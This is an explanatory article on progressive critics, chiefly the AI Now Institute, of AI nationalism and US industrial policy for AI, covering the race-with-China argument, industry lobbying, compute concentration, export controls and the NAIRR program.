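# Progressive critics of AI nationalism and US industrial policy for AI

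## Who the critics are and what they argue

AI nationalism is the view that a country's security and prosperity depend on its own strength in artificial intelligence (AI), and that the state should therefore promote AI. In the United States, its supporters mostly argue that the country must stay ahead of China in AI and that other policies should be judged by whether they help it do so. Since 2019, successive administrations have backed AI partly for this reason, by funding research, subsidizing chip factories and providing academics with computing power.

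Some progressive critics think current US industrial policy for AI is a bad deal for the public. Most of them write for or with the AI Now Institute, a New York think tank that studies the social effects of AI. They say the argument that the US must win an AI race helps the largest technology companies avoid regulation and get public money, and that nobody has shown what the public gets in return. They do not object to industrial policy in general.

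### The institute and its three main texts

AI Now began in 2017. Its early staff worked at New York University, and some also had industry affiliations. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) lists Google as a second affiliation for Meredith Whittaker and Microsoft Research for Kate Crawford. The institute's first subjects had little to do with geopolitics. The work Whittaker cited in testimony to a House committee dealt with biased police data, algorithmic accountability, and gender and race in the AI workforce and its products.

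China came up in the institute's next annual report, *AI Now 2019 Report*. Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) wrote mostly about communities and workers resisting harmful uses of AI, but they also noted that people had begun to talk of an "AI arms race". Four years later, in *Confronting Tech Power*, Kak and Myers West (2023) explained why this talk had drawn the institute's attention. It came most loudly from technology companies and the defense establishment, and it served both to increase the appetite for faster AI development and to counter calls for slower development or stronger rules.

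Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are the institute's co-executive directors. Before they wrote that report, several people from AI Now had advised the office of Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. They advised it on AI from 2021 until November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kak and Myers West therefore write partly as insiders when they praise the Biden administration's competition policy.

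*Confronting Tech Power*, published in April 2023, is an agenda for action against the concentration of economic and political power in a few companies. Kak and Myers West trace those companies' dominance to the familiar advantages of data and computing power, and to a third they call "geopolitical advantage", meaning that governments have come to see AI companies as strategic assets to boost and never restrain. In their account, what began as a talking point became the work of institutions. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, warned in a 2017 speech that China would dominate AI by 2030. By 2021 he had chaired a national commission on AI set up by Congress, and then a privately funded successor with the same aims.

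The second text, *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, September 2023), is a primer on what compute is (the chips, software and data centers behind AI models, or the number of calculations they perform), who sells it, and what governments could do about the small number of sellers. Jai Vipra, interviewed for DFD's *Trust busters come for AI's building blocks*, said one reason to focus on compute was that regulators find it easier to grasp than data, which is abstract and hard to trace.

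In March 2024, the AI Now Institute published *AI Nationalism(s)*, a collection of seven essays edited by Kak and Myers West. The collection aims to replace national competitiveness as the test of AI policy with a public benefit that citizens have debated democratically. The institute thanks Amy Kapczynski, Saule Omarova, Ganesh Sitaraman and Barry Lynn, among others, for advice on the framing. All four are known for work on law, markets and monopoly. The institute's emphasis has since shifted slightly. In *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*, Kak says that government policy will not be enough unless people also build power from below.

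### What counts as industrial policy

Kak defines AI industrial policy in the AI Now Institute collection as the investment, regulation and government spending by which a state tries to shape, and at present mostly to promote, national strength in AI. An earlier note from the AI Now Institute, announcing the project, had already stretched the category to antitrust, intellectual property and rules on algorithmic accountability. The collection supplies an example of almost every tool:

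| Tool | Example |
|---|---|
| Subsidy | Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the federal government pays companies to make semiconductors in the United States. |
| Direct investment | New York State committed $275 million to Empire AI, a computing center for a consortium of universities. |
| Public-private hybrid | In the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), AI companies offer donated resources to researchers alongside government supercomputers. |
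| Access to public assets | The UK government opens public data, including health records, to private companies. |
| Procurement | US federal agencies spent an estimated $3.3 billion on AI-related contracts in 2022. |
| Export controls | In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. |
| Antitrust | In 1984 Congress exempted research consortia from some antitrust laws, which let rival chipmakers work together. |
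| Immigration | President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for simpler visa procedures for AI specialists. |

This broad definition of industrial policy matters to the argument because it includes lax antitrust enforcement. By that standard, the United States had an industrial policy even in the decades when its officials claimed to leave the market alone. But the definition also covers almost any decision that affects a technology company, which makes the instruction to "withhold support" hard to apply. A government can refuse to pay a subsidy, but it always has an antitrust policy, even if that policy is to do nothing.

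### The de-risking state

The economist Daniela Gabor uses the term "de-risking state" for a government that builds a new market, carries most of the risk and leaves the returns to private investors. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described this approach more favorably in April 2023, when he said that modern industrial strategy was "about crowding in private investment—not replacing it".

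In the collection's opening chapter, Susannah Glickman traces the arrangement to the end of the Vietnam War. The federal government had paid for most early AI research, much of it through the Pentagon. As the war wound down, defense funding for mathematics and computer science fell, reaching a two-decade low by 1975. Engineers in Massachusetts and California who had lost defense work wanted public support for small firms that could put their skills to civilian use. Venture capitalists wanted subsidies and tax breaks, and they had a capable organizer in William J. Casey, later director of the CIA. The two groups came together at a White House conference on small business in January 1980 and left with a shared priority, the Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR). Jimmy Carter cut the program's funding, but Ronald Reagan backed it.

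SBIR had three phases. The government funded and oversaw a startup's development in the first two, and venture capitalists invested in the third. By then public money had covered the early work and the evaluation, so investors took less risk and waited less time for a payout. They also gained influence, because officials involved venture capitalists and startups in judging grants and selecting contractors. Glickman calls the result "a permanent role for VC in industrial policy".

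Chipmakers soon got help on a larger scale. Orders for American semiconductors fell suddenly in December 1984 under pressure from Japanese competitors, and the industry's lobbyists told Washington that American chipmakers' shrinking market share was a national security problem. The government responded in part by putting about half a billion dollars into SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip companies.

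The chapter comes closest to a precedent for the AI race with China in its account of the Strategic Computing Initiative, a program meant to create an AI industry with military uses. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked Congress to fund it in 1983, after Japan had announced its own AI project. DARPA officials visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction, but they used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Robert Cooper, then the agency's director, later admitted. Congress approved the money. The episode is good evidence that officials will exaggerate a rival's strength to win funding, though it doesn't show how strong China is now.

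A later DARPA director, Craig Fields, authorized a $4 million equity investment in a company that made semiconductor devices. Washington had shared the risks of private companies for years, but George H. W. Bush's administration objected to buying a stake in one. It dismissed Fields, whom it already thought too involved in commercial industry.

Glickman treats all this as more than corporate capture. She writes that federal agencies, in return for taking on risk, got seats on the boards of new companies, access to their technology and some say in its design. She does not compare what the programs cost with what they returned in taxes, jobs or better chips. Clinton's officials credited SEMATECH and the opening of Japan's market with the recovery of American chipmakers, and a defender of the policy could reply that this recovery was the public's return. Her history is more convincing about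 who carried the risk than about whether the public lost by carrying it.

The other six essays in the AI Now Institute collection deal with the present. Kak and Myers West write on the United States, Max von Thun on the European Union, Jyoti Panday and Mila T Samdub on India, Matt Davies on the United Kingdom, Sandra Makumbirofa on South Africa and Islam Al Khatib on the United Arab Emirates. The nationalisms differ a good deal. India's planners want their country to be the "AI garage" for 40 percent of the world, while the Emirates' rulers want security after oil. Dependence on American companies persists even where governments set out to escape it. For example, Mistral, the main French hope for a national champion (a company a government favors because it is thought to serve the national interest), sold a minority stake to Microsoft in February 2024.

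### The argument

Put together from the three texts, the case against current US policy has four premises.

1. The race argument turns AI companies into national assets.
2. The companies and their allies use that status to resist regulation.
3. Public support for AI passes through a concentrated market and strengthens the firms that dominate it.
4. Nobody has shown a public benefit that justifies the support.

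These critics argue that the government should withhold support from AI companies or give it only on public-interest conditions, such as requirements on wages, competition, data or the environment.

The critics recognize that a government can treat an industry as a national asset without regulating it more lightly. Kak and Myers West point to Biden's 2021 order on competition, which explicitly rejected domestic monopoly as an answer to foreign monopoly. Sullivan likewise distinguished the national interest from the interests of the largest American firms in a 2023 speech. The critics therefore need to show that companies use their status as national assets to argue for lighter regulation, and that this argument persuades legislators often enough to matter.

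Critics base their claim about concentration on the AI stack, the layers of chips, cloud services, data, models and labor that an AI product needs. Vipra and Myers West find the supply of compute "profoundly monopolized at key points". A government that wants more AI research must therefore rent computing power from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google or buy chips that Nvidia probably designed. On this view, even a program for "democratizing AI", which in US policy documents means widening access to AI research resources, can end up bringing revenue to the firms whose dominance made the program necessary.

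In their chapter for the AI Now Institute, Kak and Myers West propose that an industry deserves public support if it produces benefits that serve the national interest and would not arrive without that support. They think AI policy fails this test because officials mostly assume the benefits exist, and technology companies do not obviously lack money. They contrast it with green industrial policy, where the climate crisis provides a goal against which to measure spending and a coalition that wants the goal met. Kak also asks what else the money could buy, and whether a school system should spend on educational software before lunches.

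This premise is the most important of the four. Even if a subsidy enriched Microsoft and Nvidia, it might be worth paying if it led to treatments that no company would otherwise have developed. The profits would then be a cost that governments could try to negotiate down. The premise is also the most vulnerable, because it claims that the policy has no such benefits, and a single well-documented one would disprove it for that part of the policy. The critics were responding in early 2024 to the case that governments had made by then. AI systems have since become far more capable, which helps their opponents show that AI brings benefits but leaves open whether those benefits depended on public money.

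Withholding support and giving it with conditions are also different recommendations, and AI Now has not settled permanently on either. The collection's introduction leaves open where, "if at all", AI belongs in the economy, and Kak adopts Kapczynski and Joel Michaels's idea that industrial policy can shrink a harmful sector as well as grow a useful one.

### Other opponents and rivals

Free-market economists also dislike these subsidies. Scott Lincicome and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in a 2021 paper cited by Kak and Myers West that government plans for manufacturing are ineffective and unnecessary. But AI Now wants more government intervention than they do. It wants regulators to ban some uses of AI outright, change the structure of the market and make companies prove that they are doing no harm.

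Advocates of a China-focused industrial strategy share AI Now's belief in an active state, but want to use it to win the AI race with China. The best-known are Schmidt and Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, who has warned against "dismantling US firms that invest heavily in AI". The two sides agree on part of the problem. Schmidt's national commission complained in 2021 that commercial agendas were dictating the future of AI and that too few organizations were developing it. It recommended more public investment, but Kak and Myers West object that such money does not end dependence on those companies.

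People who fear a catastrophe oppose the race for another reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever country built it, and they call for an international halt. AI Now's writers have distanced themselves from this kind of worry. Vipra and Myers West fault those who would use export controls against existential risk "while ignoring near-term harms". Both camps could support the same limit on chip sales, but breaking up the companies that sell computing power, a central goal for AI Now, would do little by itself to remove the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

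## Whether the race with China is used to block regulation

There is good evidence that technology companies have used the race with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018. It is much harder to show that this argument changes what governments do. Whether the argument is true is a separate question, because a company can profit from an accurate warning. Critics sometimes treat proof that companies use the argument as proof that it works and that it is wrong.

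### How the argument acquired institutions

Schmidt's 2017 warning about China echoed the Chinese State Council's plan, published that year, to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) recounts that the National Security Commission on AI, a congressional commission Schmidt chaired, called in its 2021 report for more federal research money and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The commission also called for closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

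The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) notes that the commission closed on October 1, 2021, and that its private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), opened within weeks under the same two leaders, Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari. SCSP drew openly on Cold War precedents. It claimed descent from a 1956 Rockefeller study project, and Bajraktari confirmed at a Council on Foreign Relations event that a later strategy document was modeled on NSC-68, the 1950 paper that called for a large American military buildup.

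SCSP described technology platforms as "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore". It also recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI, but AI Now complains that it didn't define them. This is the clearest case of one organization both treating companies as national assets and asking for lighter rules, both of which the critics object to.

But people around the commission also wanted to slow China down, and doing so cost American companies money. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the October 2022 controls on chip exports to a small group of researchers and officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. The article also names two think tanks that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND. Both took money from Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder. The view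 that the race argument serves only to protect the industry can't explain why people who believed the argument restricted Nvidia's sales.

### What companies have said

In April 2018, an Associated Press photographer caught Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing. If a senator asked about breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to call American technology companies a key asset and say that "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The notes are unusually good evidence because he did not write them for publication. He also told the Senate that if the US restricted work on facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors.

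Three years later the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper against four antitrust bills on grounds of national security. AI Now summarizes its objections:

| Bill | CCIA's objection |
|---|---|
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | It would make it harder for companies to resist malicious activity. |
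| ACCESS Act | It would force companies to share data and connect their services with others, including foreign ones. |
| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act | It would restrict acquisitions by American companies but not by foreign rivals. |
| Ending Platform Monopolies Act | Its limits on mergers and acquisitions would put American companies at a disadvantage. |

Twelve former security officials followed with a similarly worded letter. According to AI Now, Politico then reported that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Those ties are a reason to check the officials' claims, but they do not refute them. AI Now does not answer CCIA's objections individually, and the objection about data sharing deserves an answer regardless of who paid for it.

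In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against a proposed federal privacy act, saying it could make American companies less competitive in the race with China.

California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their most powerful models before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China while its chief executive attacked state AI laws. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in every proposal. It cited beating China as a reason to build data centers faster, expand government use of AI, and loosen copyright restrictions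 on training data.

Transformer's article draws on a longer paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the article's author. The paper seems to have been published, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) cites a work by the same four people called *When the Chips Are Down*. According to the article, the paper traces the argument through the industry's campaigns and the policies the industry sought. The article's examples come from advertisements, industry papers, hearings and submissions. Tracing the argument this way is a sensible method for finding out whether companies use it, but it can't show how often they use it compared with other arguments, or what legislators would have done without it.

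The 2024 AI Now collection includes a European case in which the feared rival was mostly the United States. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in the EU's AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Mistral lobbied for lighter treatment, and its supporters said that strict rules would stop Europe from producing a competitor to the large American companies. The final law kept binding rules for foundation models but exempted open ones from some of them. Mistral made a deal with Microsoft within months of the lobbying, which shows how quickly a national champion can tie itself to the companies it was supposed to rival. The case is weaker evidence that the argument for protecting a national champion defeats regulation, because Europe regulated anyway.

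By 2026 American companies no longer all took the same position. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed a system of global AI governance that China could join, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for limiting the pace of AI development and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. The critics' 2023 description of the industry does not fit these statements well, although a call for future coordination restricts a company less than a law that binds it now.

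### Whether the argument changes policy

The most direct testimony comes from Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz. He has said that policymakers who favor regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China and start to talk about helping American companies win, according to Responsible Statecraft. Hashim told the same outlet that experienced lobbyists keep talking about China "because it works". But Andreessen has an interest in seeming persuasive, and Hashim infers from lobbyists' continued use of the argument that it works, although lobbyists also keep using arguments that fail.

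*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses connected unfettered AI development with American values, and that several senators then did the same. But senators often hold these views before a hearing, and when both parties already agree with a witness, a transcript can't show who persuaded whom. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that at a hearing in May 2025, both the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that the United States must beat China.

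The outcomes of the bills are also hard to interpret. Neither the four antitrust bills nor the privacy act became law, but the companies fought them with many arguments besides China. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the campaign against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and his stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. Warnings about China may have helped to stop that bill, but a year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices.

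Federal policy in 2025 seems to be the critics' strongest evidence. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day in office, and that July his administration published an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up government purchases of AI. OpenAI and other companies had asked for much of this. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, justified the revocation by pointing to R1, a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But Trump had promised the revocation during his campaign, and DeepSeek released R1 only on the day it happened, so Sacks was using the race argument to defend a decision already made.

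The backgrounds of the administration's staff may also explain the plan. Sacks had invested in AI and technology companies, his colleague Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, a company with large Pentagon contracts. People with this background might well have written a similar plan even if China had no AI industry. Axios reporters found that Biden administration officials were privately preoccupied with keeping China from winning, but that administration still issued an order on AI safety and tightened antitrust enforcement. Belief in the race does not by itself produce deregulation, though it probably makes deregulation easier to defend when a government already wants it.

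### How well the argument describes China

China does regulate its companies, although a common version of the race argument holds that it leaves them free to do as they like. In 2023, AI Now pointed to antitrust penalties against Alibaba and Tencent and to a growing body of Chinese data protection law, though it added that the law might be neither sufficient nor well enforced. The Chinese government has since gone further. *As US tech leaders call for rules on AI* (Carr 2026) describes an extensive Chinese system of AI rules, assessments, filings and technical standards. The American industry has cited China as a competitor without rules, but its executives sometimes also cite it as an example of too much regulation. At one of the Senate hearings, Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia AI, warned senators against copying China's regulations.

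The claim that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, is also doubtful. China's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an aging population. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led project on that scale would need. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American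 companies.

Other evidence suggests that China is a serious competitor in AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) noted that in mid-2026 Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) and Moonshot released several highly capable open models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reported that a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led all open models on an independent index. The best American models were still some months ahead. If the critics' case depended on China being weak, it would have become less convincing every year since 2023.

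In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney, who studies race and AI at the University of Cambridge, argues that American rhetoric about an AI arms race draws on old anti-Chinese racism and casts the US and China as civilizations bound to clash. AI Now had already disputed one generalization of this kind, that Chinese people do not care much about privacy, by pointing to heated debate in China over facial recognition in housing complexes. Techdirt's *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The ‘TikTok Ban’* (2026) predicts that the xenophobia of the campaign against TikTok will spread to AI policy. Racism in an argument doesn't make its figures on chips or models wrong, but it may help explain why sweeping claims about what "the Chinese" want get so little scrutiny in Washington.

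Defenders of the race argument have several good replies. Robert Atkinson warns against dismantling large American companies because they pay for a great deal of AI research and breaking them up would do nothing to their Chinese rivals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense think tank, adds that Beijing uses every tool of state power to give its own companies an advantage. On that view, China penalized Alibaba to steer it, and the penalties do not show that China treats its companies as strictly as American reformers would treat theirs. AI Now itself reports that some scholars read the penalties this way. This reading creates a problem for CCIA, however, because it means a government can discipline its largest companies and still expect them to compete abroad.

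Defenders can also say that a country doesn't need to pursue AGI to be a serious rival. Sacks has defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, the United States should worry about cheap Chinese models spreading through the world's factories and offices, despite China's lack of interest in AGI. I think this is their best reply, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism of the race to AGI does not address it.

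China may be trying to influence American regulation. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, describes an OpenAI report on operators in China who used OpenAI's models to join the American debate over data centers. OpenAI builds data centers and benefits from discrediting their opponents. Two months earlier, Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, described a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures was paying influencers to present China as a technological threat. Neither campaign is evidence about whether a data center will raise a town's electricity bills.

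Even if China is a formidable rival, opponents of a particular law still have to show that it would slow American companies enough to matter. CCIA tried to do this for its four bills, in general terms. Most of the slogans include no such argument, and it is hard to see how requiring consent for facial recognition would cancel out an American lead in advanced chips.

### When security restricts American companies

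The United States no longer fits Kak and Myers West's 2023 description of governments that never restrain AI companies. The chip controls were already an exception when they wrote, and the government has since extended them several times. Defenders of the race often want the controls to be tighter. *Our AI Race with China* (Rosen 2026) approvingly reports testimony in favor of rigorous enforcement. Nvidia opposes the controls and says America wins by selling its technology to the world, so powerful companies are now on both sides of the race argument.

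In November 2026, the US government was closely involved with Nvidia, both protecting its leadership and restricting its market. Nvidia's board had dismissed the chief executive, Jensen Huang, then reinstated him after 11 days, saying it had heard from senior levels of the government. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Trump later said he "felt very strongly that he should come back". During those days, the Commerce Department also issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology. Under the rule, data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies would need licenses for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

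The restrictions on Anthropic went further. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that they were offline worldwide for 18 days that month. Officials had become alarmed at how well such models could find weaknesses in software. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes an administration wavering between two incompatible narratives, one about outrunning China and one about AI that is too dangerous to release.

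The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, threw out one designation and called the government's justification "slim" (MINT Lab, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld another in September by two votes to one (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

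These cases disprove the claim that strategic importance always shields a company. They are weaker evidence against the claim that companies use their strategic importance to resist the kinds of regulation AI Now wants. Chip controls and the Pentagon's designation don't help workers, consumers or smaller competitors, and the Pentagon used the designation to punish a company for trying to limit military uses of its product. The June withdrawal comes closest to safety regulation, but it was based on a power over exports rather than on a published standard for when a model is safe. The critics could more accurately say that national-asset status exposes companies to control for security purposes, while often weakening the case for other rules.

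By then Kak's position had less to do with China. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) had already turned to how the race for AGI is used as an excuse not to regulate. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on September 11, 2026, at a Johns Hopkins event on China policy in Washington, Kak warned against letting the sudden alarm over AI safety lead to checkbox certification instead of real oversight. The next day, Amodei published his proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told him to slow down if he wished but to stop asking for antitrust law to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Kak shares some of Sacks's suspicion of rules the industry designs for itself. But Sacks would rely on product liability and the market, while Kak told reporters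 that the country needs a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job".

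## Whether public spending on AI strengthens the largest firms

A handful of companies dominate the supply of compute, and some public spending on AI goes to them. But NAIRR, the federal program the critics discuss most, is far too small to explain their dominance. State tax breaks for data centers are probably worth more to the largest companies, though it seems these companies would have led the market anyway.

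### Chips, factories and clouds

In a 2023 study, Vipra and Myers West examined compute at three layers of the AI stack and found that a small group of companies controlled each one.

| Layer | Leading companies in 2023 | Main barriers to entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with its competitors at least a year behind | Most AI developers know CUDA, the software that runs Nvidia's chips. |
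| Chip fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan, with roughly 70 to 80 percent of revenue from the most advanced chips | A factory costs more than $20 billion, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the necessary machines. |
| Cloud services | Amazon (32 percent of the market), Microsoft (23 percent) and Google (10 percent) | A provider needs large data centers and thousands of scarce chips. |

These figures are now history, and the cloud shares cover all cloud computing, of which AI was only a part.

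Only Nvidia, AMD and Intel designed the most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most large models. One AMD chip reportedly beat an older Nvidia chip on many measures. But programmers had built so many tools around CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, that switching to another company's chip meant extra work, even when the hardware was good.

The obstacle in fabrication was money. A new factory cost about $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023. Fabrication costs were rising by 11 percent a year and design costs by 24 percent, while the semiconductor market grew by only 7 percent, which left room for fewer competitors over time. Cloud companies faced a similar problem of scale, since perhaps 325 to 1,400 of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centers could hold an AI supercomputer.

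A company that controls one layer of the AI supply chain can use it to gain an advantage in another. TSMC was the only manufacturer of both Nvidia's and AMD's high-end chips, so it could decide whose orders to fill first. Cloud companies sold computing power to young AI labs at deep discounts, often together with an investment, and got long-term customers in return. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider this way and got the right to sell access to OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers.

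Nvidia used its chips to gain influence over the cloud market. It gave smaller cloud companies early access to its scarce H100 chip and invested $100 million in one of them, CoreWeave, which then borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. Even Microsoft ended up renting from CoreWeave. So the dominant companies do compete with one another, and Nvidia helped create a new competitor for the others. But according to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), CoreWeave's filings for its stock market listing showed heavy debts and an almost complete reliance on large technology companies such as Microsoft.

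Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) provide more recent data on ownership in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They collected public information on about 500 systems and found that companies' share of total computing performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but the true private share may be even higher because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

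Private ownership doesn't necessarily mean concentration, though. The largest system that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025, with hardware that cost an estimated $7 billion, belonged to xAI, which Elon Musk had founded two years earlier. A newcomer could still enter the market, but only by raising billions of dollars.

### What the NAIRR plan would have paid for

Schmidt's security commission warned about concentration in 2021 and called for "democratizing" AI. The task force Congress ordered to design NAIRR similarly described an "access divide" separating researchers at well-resourced companies and universities from everyone else.

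The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion, an average of $375 million a year, would pay for computing, data and other resources. The government would choose a new group of providers every two years, spend $750 million on each group and keep each for six years. In *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, their chapter of the 2024 collection, Kak and Myers West add that the plan capped each provider at $200 million and required at least six providers in a group.

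They describe this as a licensing regime for commercial clouds and a subsidy to a concentrated market. The cap would not have prevented that. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google had each won the maximum, they would have taken $600 million of a $750 million round.

But the task force wanted a mix of conventional servers, computing clusters, supercomputers and cloud services from "a variety of providers", so the money could have gone to a university's supercomputer center as well as to commercial clouds. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) described the resources as mainly owned by third parties, which leaves open who those parties would be. Vipra and Myers West made the criticism more carefully, writing that the plan would allow, and probably require, a contract with a large cloud company while chips were scarce.

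The critics had a precedent in CloudBank, a National Science Foundation (NSF) portal through which researchers use cloud services for approved projects. It offered four commercial providers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to put the full NAIRR plan into law, required NAIRR to include "public cloud providers" (companies that rent computing to any customer) but did not specify how the government would pay them. The 2023 version also did not require that researchers be able to move their work between clouds.

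Kak and Myers West doubt that even NAIRR's $2.6 billion budget could compete with the industry, since Amazon alone had pledged $35 billion for data centers in Virginia. The pledge is about 13 times NAIRR's budget, but Amazon planned to spend the money by 2040, and at about $2 billion a year it is only about five times as large. Industry-wide spending supports their point better. Large technology companies spent more than $180 billion on data center expansion and infrastructure in 2024, according to the AI Now Institute, and NAIRR's $375 million a year would be about 0.2 percent of that.

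NAIRR's small size weakens the claim that it would entrench the largest companies, as well as the claim that it could challenge them. A provider at the $200 million cap would get about $33 million a year for six years, which would hardly affect Amazon's position in the market.

### What NAIRR has become

NSF started a pilot in 2024 without waiting for Congress to fund the full plan. Some donors to the pilot gave computing credits or access to their models only to researchers at certain types of institution, or only for certain types of work.

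TechNews, a Taiwanese outlet, reported in June 2026 that Nvidia was giving researchers in the pilot at least four of its DGX server nodes for at least a month. That much computing power is useful to a university laboratory but tiny compared with xAI's machine, which had 200,000 chips. The pilot's other partners include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026).

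In September 2026 NSF announced that it would turn the pilot into a lasting program. By then the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had more than 25 private-sector and nonprofit partners (Jamison 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run a new operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on an award of $35 million over five years (San Diego Supercomputer Center 2026). That is $7 million a year, compared with the $55 million to $65 million a year the task force had budgeted for an operator. The award can't be used to buy computers. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals, says the money is for operations, management and coordination.

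NSF is also spending $100 million on regional computing hubs, starting with ten, according to Bennet's *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (2026).

The critics' forecast was partly wrong. They expected large public payments to commercial clouds, but NAIRR has so far relied heavily on donations and government machines, and two public universities will run it. They were more accurate about who would set the terms. A donor that picks the eligible researchers has some influence over which research gets done, and students who learn on donated Nvidia servers will probably learn CUDA. However, Kak and Myers West do not identify a project that a donor's limits excluded, so it is hard to judge how much this influence matters.

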